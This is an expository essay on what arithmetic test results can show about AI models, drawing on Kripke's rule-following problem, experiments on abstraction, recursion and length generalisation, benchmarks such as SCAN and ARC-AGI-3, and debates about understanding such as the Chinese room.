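### Dispositions and simplicity

One reply to Kripke is that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. You were disposed to answer 125 to 68+57 before anyone asked you, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

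Kripke raises three problems for this reply. The first is that dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for any human brain to take in. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas a person could add the largest numbers only with a brain the size of the universe, and that person's answers would show little about the dispositions of people with ordinary brains.

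The second problem is that this view can't treat consistent errors as errors. If what you mean is whatever you are disposed to answer, someone who reliably answers 28 to 19+19 means something other than addition and has made no mistake. The third problem is that dispositions describe what you will say, not what you should say.

The last two problems hardly affect arithmetic tests, because the tester supplies the standard of correctness. The tester wants to know the model's dispositions, meaning the answers it would give to untested sums, and can include the finite limits in the claim, as in "adds numbers of up to 100 digits". But this reply doesn't help the tester find out what those dispositions are.

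Another reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis argued that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas quadding means doing something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main objections. The first is that it isn't clear how a notion of naturalness designed for physical properties applies to mathematical functions. The second is that people don't seem to work out what they mean by comparing hypotheses about their past behaviour and choosing the simplest.

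The second objection does not apply to a tester, who compares hypotheses from the outside. Scientists do this all the time, and it would be odd to take quus seriously without some reason to expect a change at 57. But training may not favour what seems simple to the tester. All ten of Zhou and colleagues' networks were perfect at the training lengths, and a tester who assumed from this that they had all learned addition would have been right about some and wrong about others.

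### Learning in the limit

Formal learning theory, a mathematical approach to induction that began in the 1960s, studies which ways of forming beliefs eventually lead to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. A bold ornithologist says yes after seeing the first black raven and changes her mind only if she sees one of another colour. She will eventually settle on the right answer, whichever it is. A cautious ornithologist who refuses to generalise will never reach the right answer if all ravens are black.

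A tester can likewise assume that a model adds until it gets a sum wrong. Suppose the model either adds or follows quus with some threshold, and the tester keeps trying larger numbers. The tester is right from the start if the model adds, and otherwise will eventually pass the threshold and see a wrong sum. A tester who always suspects a threshold just beyond the largest number tested would never conclude that a model adds, even when it does. This is a reason to start by assuming addition, even if addition is no simpler or more natural than quus.

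However, the tester never learns when they have found the right rule. The encyclopedia quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The result also depends on which rival explanations are possible. For example, if the model may slip at random, one wrong answer no longer rules out that it adds, and the tester needs a rule for how many errors to tolerate. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) looks for a training length after which a learner can settle on a single rule that is right at every length. The results on C-RASP show that in general nobody can compute such a length.

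Barman and colleagues object that learning in the limit assumes that words keep the same meaning as the evidence grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. This is a good objection to using the method against the sceptic, but it doesn't give a tester a reason to avoid the method, because the tester has already fixed what the plus sign means.

### Correction by others, and looking inside

Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines which rule she follows. Instead, we say that someone means addition when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes look like slips in carrying out our procedure. This judgment is useful because it helps us decide whether to rely on someone, such as a grocer selling us five apples. But deciding whether someone agrees with us also requires following a rule, so critics argue that the solution depends on the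 kind of fact the sceptic denies.

Barman and colleagues add that this solution suits people better than models. People keep correcting one another as they speak, whereas a test compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past judgements. This is true of a single test, but developers also correct models through further training, so the contrast is weaker over a model's whole development. Their other point is more important here. A community can determine which answer is correct, but that doesn't show which ability produced it. Agreement on the answers to an arithmetic test therefore doesn't show how a model will do on the next sum.

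The remaining reply is to look at the mechanism. Kripke considers the idea that a machine could embody addition, and answers that a real machine is finite and can break down. The machine alone does not determine which of its outputs are malfunctions, because that depends on what its designer intended. This is again a problem about meaning, but evidence about the mechanism can be a much stronger basis for predicting untested answers than another thousand correct sums.

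The digit rule in column addition has only 200 cases, so a tester can check them all and rule out a quus-like exception within a single column. If researchers can also show that a system applies the same step to every column and passes the carry on correctly, then the system can add numbers of any length it has room for. Wei's cellular automaton comes close to meeting these conditions because its design guarantees that the same step is repeated. The evidence from inside large language models is far less complete and comes from interventions on a limited number of sums.

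### Carrying a formula over to new numbers

Barman and colleagues conclude from Kripke's argument that tests should directly examine abstraction and recursion. Abstraction here means replacing particular numbers with variables to get a general formula, and recursion means applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output. They tested ten open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

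The abstraction test used 214 GSM8K word problems, each paired with a new problem that has the same structure. In one source problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each. The model had to write the formula $(a-b-c)d$ for her income. In a separate step, it received its own formula and the numbers from the paired problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for \$17 each. The answer is \$3,485.

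| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the new problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Applying its own formula to the new numbers | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| The same with numbers of up to 13 digits | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models score almost the same when they solve problems directly, but the smaller one loses 18 points when it has to go through a formula. That is about 39 problems, too many to attribute to chance, while the larger model loses only about ten. Similar direct scores can therefore hide a difference in how well models write and use general formulas.

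The drop with very large numbers is weaker evidence about abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to the ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the large ones. In a control test, the researchers told the model which number belonged to which variable and let it solve the large-number problems directly. It got 45.3% right, compared with 43.5% using its own formula. Using the formula therefore lowered its accuracy very little, and most of the errors probably came from calculating with 13-digit numbers. The models also had to give exact answers without long reasoning, which the researchers had turned off in Qwen3.

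### Adding by a supplied rule

In the recursion test, the prompt contained a complete procedure for column addition. At each step, the model had to remove the last digit from both numbers, update the carry and put the new digit at the front of the answer so far. For 95+17 the steps are:

| First number | Second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
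| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The remaining carry then goes in front to give 112. The models had to write out every step and then the sum, for 100 pairs of numbers at each length.

Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. Barman and colleagues take such declines as a sign that models have not fully learned to use recursion. But a learner with the right rule and occasional slips would also get worse. If 90% of five-step calculations are right, the slip model predicts $0.9^{7}$ for 35 steps, because 35 is seven times 5:

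| Model | Correct at 5 digits | Slip model's prediction at 35 | Correct at 35 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 25% | 0% |

At 50 digits, Qwen got 28% of the sums right, while a constant rate of slips would predict 35%. With 100 sums per length, the result is compatible with a constant rate. If Qwen's true accuracy at 5 digits were 87%, the prediction would be 38%. The decline in its accuracy is therefore not evidence against its having a rule.

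Llama's result doesn't fit a constant error rate per digit. Even if its true accuracy at 5 digits were only 75%, at a constant rate it should have got about 13 of the 100 longest sums right, and it got none. Either its error rate per digit rises with length, as Hou and colleagues found for other models, or its method stops working somewhere between 5 and 35 digits. The final scores don't show which explanation is correct.

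Qwen's written steps reveal more than its scores. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 had correct written steps. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 matched the result of its own written steps. It almost always removed the digits correctly, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had written the same carry at every step. For 55,900+40,560, it put a 0 in front of the answer at each step, which led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96,460.

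Qwen must have been adding in some other way while it filled in the steps. It clearly failed to follow the supplied rule, which illustrates that a correct answer is weak evidence of the procedure behind it. This failure isn't evidence that Qwen can't add, since a pupil who ignores the teacher's method and gets the right answer by her own can still add. The slip model's success with Qwen is therefore evidence about Qwen's own unknown method, not the one in the prompt.

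These results come from one group of models, with Qwen's extended reasoning turned off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not in the group, got about half of its 344-digit sums right in tests by Hou and colleagues. A collapse in accuracy before 35 digits is therefore not typical of language models in general.

### Extra help with longer sums

Barman and colleagues also trained models on sums up to a certain length and tested several ways to help them with longer ones. One method gives the model a single embedding for each number's value and a separate part that writes the answer column by column. Another keeps the ordinary text and adds an embedding of each number's value. They also tried position labels like those of McLeish and colleagues.

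| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Training lengths | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain text | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, column by column | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added value embeddings | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, position labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

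Llama-3.2-1B failed to add longer numbers even when its activations held better information about the sum. After the model was trained on plain text, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from its activations only 12.7% of the time. Adding value embeddings raised this to 84.8%, but the model still got just 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

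The position labels worked best, though far less well than in the original experiments. The original networks were trained on 20 million sums with the digits reversed, while these models were trained on 50,000 sums in the usual order. The low scores in the last column therefore reflect this training setup more than the limits of position labels.

Barman and colleagues think the improvements support their diagnosis, because each method adds structure that the examples don't provide. But finite examples don't determine how to continue for any learner, including a child at school, and some learners still add correctly. Kripke's argument can't be used to predict which ones will fail, or at what length. If a failure counts as proof that finite examples aren't enough, and a success as proof that the added structure caused it, no result could count against the diagnosis. Only experiments can show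 whether a particular model will add longer numbers correctly.

### Ruling out rivals one at a time

A test can't exclude every rule that differs from addition, but it can exclude any rival that someone describes precisely enough. The tester works out where the rival and addition give different answers and includes such a sum:

| Rival rule | Revealing sum | Right answer | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
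| Quus with a threshold of 57 | 68+57 | 125 | 5 |
| Add each column and ignore carries | 47+58 | 105 | 95 |
| Use the hundreds digit only for a carry | 241+320 | 561 | 061 |
| Check only four columns for a carry | 45,555+54,445 | 100,000 | 00,000 |

A model that gets the first sum right doesn't follow this version of quus, although it may follow one with a higher threshold. Several sums of each kind are better than one, because a model could misapply either rule and give a misleading answer on a single sum.

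The rival rules worth testing are those that a model's training or design could produce, such as the last three in the table. Nothing suggests that a network trained on random sums would get every sum right except one arbitrary pair of 20-digit numbers, so a tester loses little by ignoring that possibility. Failures at the longest training length, in a missing block of examples or on long carries are much more likely, because researchers have seen networks fail in these places or can explain why they would.

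Choosing sums in this way can also greatly reduce the number needed. The learner that checks only four columns fails on about 0.07% of random 20-digit sums, so it would get all of 1,000 random sums right about half the time. A tester would need around 4,200 random sums to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but only one sum if it has a carry that runs through five columns.

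## From arithmetic scores to claims about understanding

Well-chosen sums can show a good deal about how a system adds. People often want to conclude more than that, for example that the system can learn concepts in general, or that it understands what it is doing. Getting there from a test score takes four steps:

1. The system got the sums right because it follows a rule for addition.
2. It learned that rule from examples.
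3. If it can learn addition, it can learn other concepts too.
4. Learning concepts in this way is understanding, or at least evidence of it.

A pocket calculator satisfies the first claim but not the second, since its designers built the rule in. Tests alone can't fully establish either claim. Kripke showed that many rules fit any finite set of answers, and Chollet showed that we can infer little about learning from a score unless we know what the system started with. Even if a network has learned to add, it is an open question whether we can infer anything from this about other concepts or about understanding.

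### The same designs on three datasets

The claim that arithmetic stands for other concepts can mean that a design which learns arithmetic well will also learn other rules if someone trains it on them. Researchers can check this by training the same designs on several datasets. SCAN is a dataset of commands that a network has to translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. PCFG consists of instructions for manipulating strings, such as reversing a list of symbols. Like HINT, both have tests with longer problems than those in training. Li, Zhu and colleagues give these results, with typed symbols for HINT:

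| System | SCAN, longer outputs | PCFG, longer instructions | HINT, longer expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20% | 85% | 78.2% |
| NeSS | 100% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine | 100% | 100% | 83.7% |

NeSS combines a neural network with a stack, a simple memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The SCAN results alone suggest that NeSS is far better than the transformer at learning rules, but the other two columns suggest the opposite.

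NeSS scored about 0% even on HINT expressions from its own training set and on PCFG problems drawn in the same way as the training examples, so its zeros don't show that it learned arithmetic and then failed to extend it. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, its stack operations can't represent PCFG's functions of two inputs, and long sequences with a large vocabulary make its search for the right steps harder. HINT's four operators also take two inputs. Li, Zhu and colleagues adapted NeSS to these datasets themselves. Its designers might have got better results, but only by changing it substantially.

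NeSS did well on SCAN partly because its components suit that dataset. One of them sorts words into categories, and without it accuracy fell to about 20% in three of five runs. Success on one dataset can therefore depend on how well the design matches the task, and this applies to arithmetic datasets too. The Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine is better evidence of a general method, because one design did well on all three datasets. But all three are small artificial languages with fixed rules, and most everyday concepts don't follow fixed rules.

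### Is the transformer nearly perfect on SCAN?

The transformer's 20% on SCAN seems to contradict the HINT paper. Li and colleagues write that their best transformer design is nearly perfect on SCAN, including its tests of length, and conclude that HINT is harder. Both figures go back to Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, who trained the design on SCAN with different limits on the number of actions in a training example:

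| Longest output in training | Accuracy on longer outputs |
|---|---|
| 22 actions (the original test) | 20% |
| 24 actions | 12% |
| 25 actions | 71% |
| 26 actions or more | 100% |

Both figures are correct, but they come from different tests. The later table uses the original limit of 22, while Li and colleagues rely on the results for higher limits.

Four more actions make such a difference because the original limit removes some combinations of words from the training data. These combinations make up 80% of the original test. A network that handled every familiar combination and none of the missing ones would score exactly 20%. However, the overall score doesn't show which commands the transformer got right. HINT's test of large values has the same flaw, since it requires local digit cases that never occur in training.

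The comparison is therefore poor evidence that HINT is harder than SCAN. The transformer's 78.2% on long HINT expressions is well above its score on the original SCAN test and well below its score on the easier versions. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall on HINT to deeper nesting and to symbols that depend on others far away. They may be right, but the tests also differ in how much longer their examples are than the training examples. HINT's test expressions have up to twice as many operators as its training expressions, while SCAN's longest output has 48 actions, less than twice the training limit of 26.

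### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The claim about other concepts could also mean that a system that has learned to add can pick up unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability without any arithmetic. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells, with no words, numbers or instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Chollet helped design the games, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

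The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If people typically complete a level in $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so the first of five levels contributes a fifteenth of the total. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.50%. A model that completed only the first level of each game, taking three times as many moves as people, would have scored 0.7%.

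The same model had scored 82.2% on Ni's number tasks with numbers of familiar lengths. A system can evidently be quite good at arithmetic and still do very badly at a test of learning new rules. The games also require more than adding, since a player has to explore and work out the goal.

However, part of the failure came from the test setup. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. These people could remember their earlier thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning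 and summarise the older parts. The average human tester scored an estimated 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. ARC Prize at first defended the standard setup as the fairest way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was reporting results for both setups:

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
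|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September figures, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's November figures. In the standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it writes down. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning turned off, well above its best score in the standard setup.

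Each score is therefore a result for a model together with its memory. Comparing scores from different setups can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard setup, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

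Other kinds of help can give away part of the solution. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build software around the models, using three of the public games as examples. With one such system, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Unlike the memory features, which contain nothing about any game, the software evidently contained strategies that suited some games.

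GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% shows that a current model can learn the rules of these games from very little experience, though the ability may not extend to everything else one might call learning a concept. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, with 81.7% on the previous test in the series and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests require a model to work out unfamiliar rules, but the earlier one uses still pictures instead of games. If a model can do well on one of two such similar tests and badly on the other, a high arithmetic score gives little reason to expect that a model can learn unrelated concepts.

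ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive and says the key question is how robust the ability is.

### Does a perfect adder understand addition?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether correct behaviour is enough for understanding. A pocket calculator is a good test case because it adds any numbers that fit on its display essentially perfectly.

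In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

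Searle's Chinese room argument applies equally to addition. Suppose the person in the room has the 200 cases of the local digit rule, written in symbols she has never seen, and instructions for working through the columns. She could add numbers of any length without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. A calculator also adds without this knowledge, and Searle holds that an adding machine understands nothing.

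A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands. Searle answers that she could memorise the rules and work in the open air, and she still wouldn't understand. This is convincing for addition, since the memorised rules would not help her work out how many apples are in two bags. But if someone taught her to connect the symbols with counting, it would be less obvious that she was still missing something.

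Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could pass any test of conversation within that length, but Block thinks it would be about as intelligent as a toaster. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

No one could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, but a data centre could store the equivalent table for sums of numbers with up to eight digits. It would have $10^{16}$ entries of 28 bits each, or about 35 petabytes, and would give the same answers as an eight-digit calculator. To handle nine digits, the table would need a hundred times as many entries, while the calculator would need only one more column. Block's argument therefore counts only against the table,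 since the calculator works out each sum.

Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. On this view, a machine whose states played every role that understanding plays in a person would understand, whatever it was made of. Functionalists can still deny that calculators understand addition, because a calculator turns key presses into digits but can't count apples, decide whether a story calls for addition, or notice that 59 can't be the answer to 37+58.

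So a functionalist can agree with Searle about the calculator. They disagree about a machine that could do all those other things as well. The functionalist would say it understands, but Searle would deny that if the machine were only running a program. No arithmetic score could settle the disagreement, because both would expect the machine to get the sums right.

However, functionalism suggests also testing whether a model connects numbers to the things they measure. Mistral Small 4 calculated 11×330 correctly but answered that 11 boards have a total length of 3,630 metres. It failed to connect the number to the size of a board. An ordinary multiplication test would have marked the calculation correct.

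### Competence and performance

A system can also fail a test of an ability it has. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and other things unrelated to the language. A tester observes only performance and has to infer competence from it.

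SCAN is an extreme example. Csordás and colleagues reprint earlier results in which networks trained on outputs of up to 36 actions failed on every command that required a longer output. When the researchers ignored where each network stopped and cut off its output at the correct length, the score was 100%. The networks had produced the right actions but had learned to stop at positions familiar from training.

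A model can also fail because researchers stop training it too early. On COGS, a dataset that tests whether models can work out the logical structure of English sentences, the original transformer scored 35% on new types of sentence. The researchers had stopped training once it did well on ordinary test sentences. When Csordás and colleagues reran the original program without stopping early, the score rose to 65%. This evidence differs from the SCAN result because longer training produces a different network. The network that scored 35% may really have lacked the ability, but its failure was weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

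A pass can mislead too, since a system may get the right answers from a shortcut or a memorised table. Neither a pass nor a failure is decisive by itself. But if a tester could blame every failure on performance rather than a lack of understanding, no result would count against a system. To make that explanation credible, the tester has to identify the obstacle and remove it without supplying the ability being tested.

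Cutting off the output in SCAN at the correct length gives a model little help with the ability being tested, because the length doesn't reveal which actions to write. Letting a model keep its reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 also gives little such help. But a calculator does the carrying for the model, so giving it one defeats a test of whether the model itself can carry. If a model still fails with enough memory, clear instructions and several attempts, it most likely lacks the ability, although some other obstacle could have gone unnoticed.

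### Exact rules or signs of abstraction

Two papers from September 2026 show how much conclusions about a model's understanding depend on the standard applied. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. They argue that a close approximation isn't enough, however accurate it is on the training range.

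Their clearest example is a network that learns to square numbers. A common type of network can only draw the curve $x^2$ as a series of straight segments. A segment from 1 to 2 that is right at both ends gives 2.5 for 1.5², which is really 2.25. If a segment has width $h$ and joins two correct points on a curve $f$, the error is at most

$$\frac{h^2}{8}\max|f''|$$

For $x^2$, the second derivative $f''$ is always 2, so segments of width 1 allow an error of up to 0.25. Halving the width divides the maximum error by four but never removes it. Beyond the training range, the last segment continues in a straight line. If it ran from 3 to 4, the network would give 58 for 10².

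This argument works well for curves but less well for addition. The sum of two quantities is a linear function, and Rocha and colleagues accept that such networks can learn linear functions. They say that turning a fitted network's output into a definite label doesn't make the network exact. But if a network gets all 200 cases of the local digit rule right and applies the rule reliably in every column, no cases remain in which an approximation could go wrong.

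Rocha and colleagues also argue that existing networks are exact only where people have built the right structure into them. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour suggests that this claim is too strong. ARC Prize saw it record the rules of a game in its own shorthand. When it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added rules for combat and moving guards. Such a program follows its rules exactly even though a trained network wrote it, but the rules themselves may still be wrong.

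Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, apply a less demanding standard. They argue against the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They gave models descriptions of fictional languages whose rules are rare or unknown in real languages, without examples of correct output. Familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer, so a model had to make some use of what the instructions meant.

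Zimmerman and colleagues collected 50 answers to each task from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it to some extent, and for most rules, most of the models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly, while others were far off. They conclude that the models form abstractions based on meaning, but say explicitly that this is not evidence of understanding equivalent to a human's. They also accept that no sharp line separates superficial patterns from abstract ones. Ruling out the most superficial explanation therefore does not show how abstract the models' patterns are.

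Zimmerman and colleagues and Rocha and colleagues could draw different conclusions from the same score while agreeing on the facts. When Yan and colleagues replaced digits with letters, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56% of the sums right. Remembering sums in ordinary digits would help little with this task, and guessing would almost never produce a correct answer of a dozen letters. Zimmerman and colleagues could reasonably take the result as evidence that the model had used the meaning of the instructions. Rocha and colleagues would want to know whether it had carried out the rule exactly, and 44% of its answers were wrong. The lower standard is enough for testing whether the model can work with an unfamiliar notation at all, but anyone who plans to use its sums without checking them needs the higher one.
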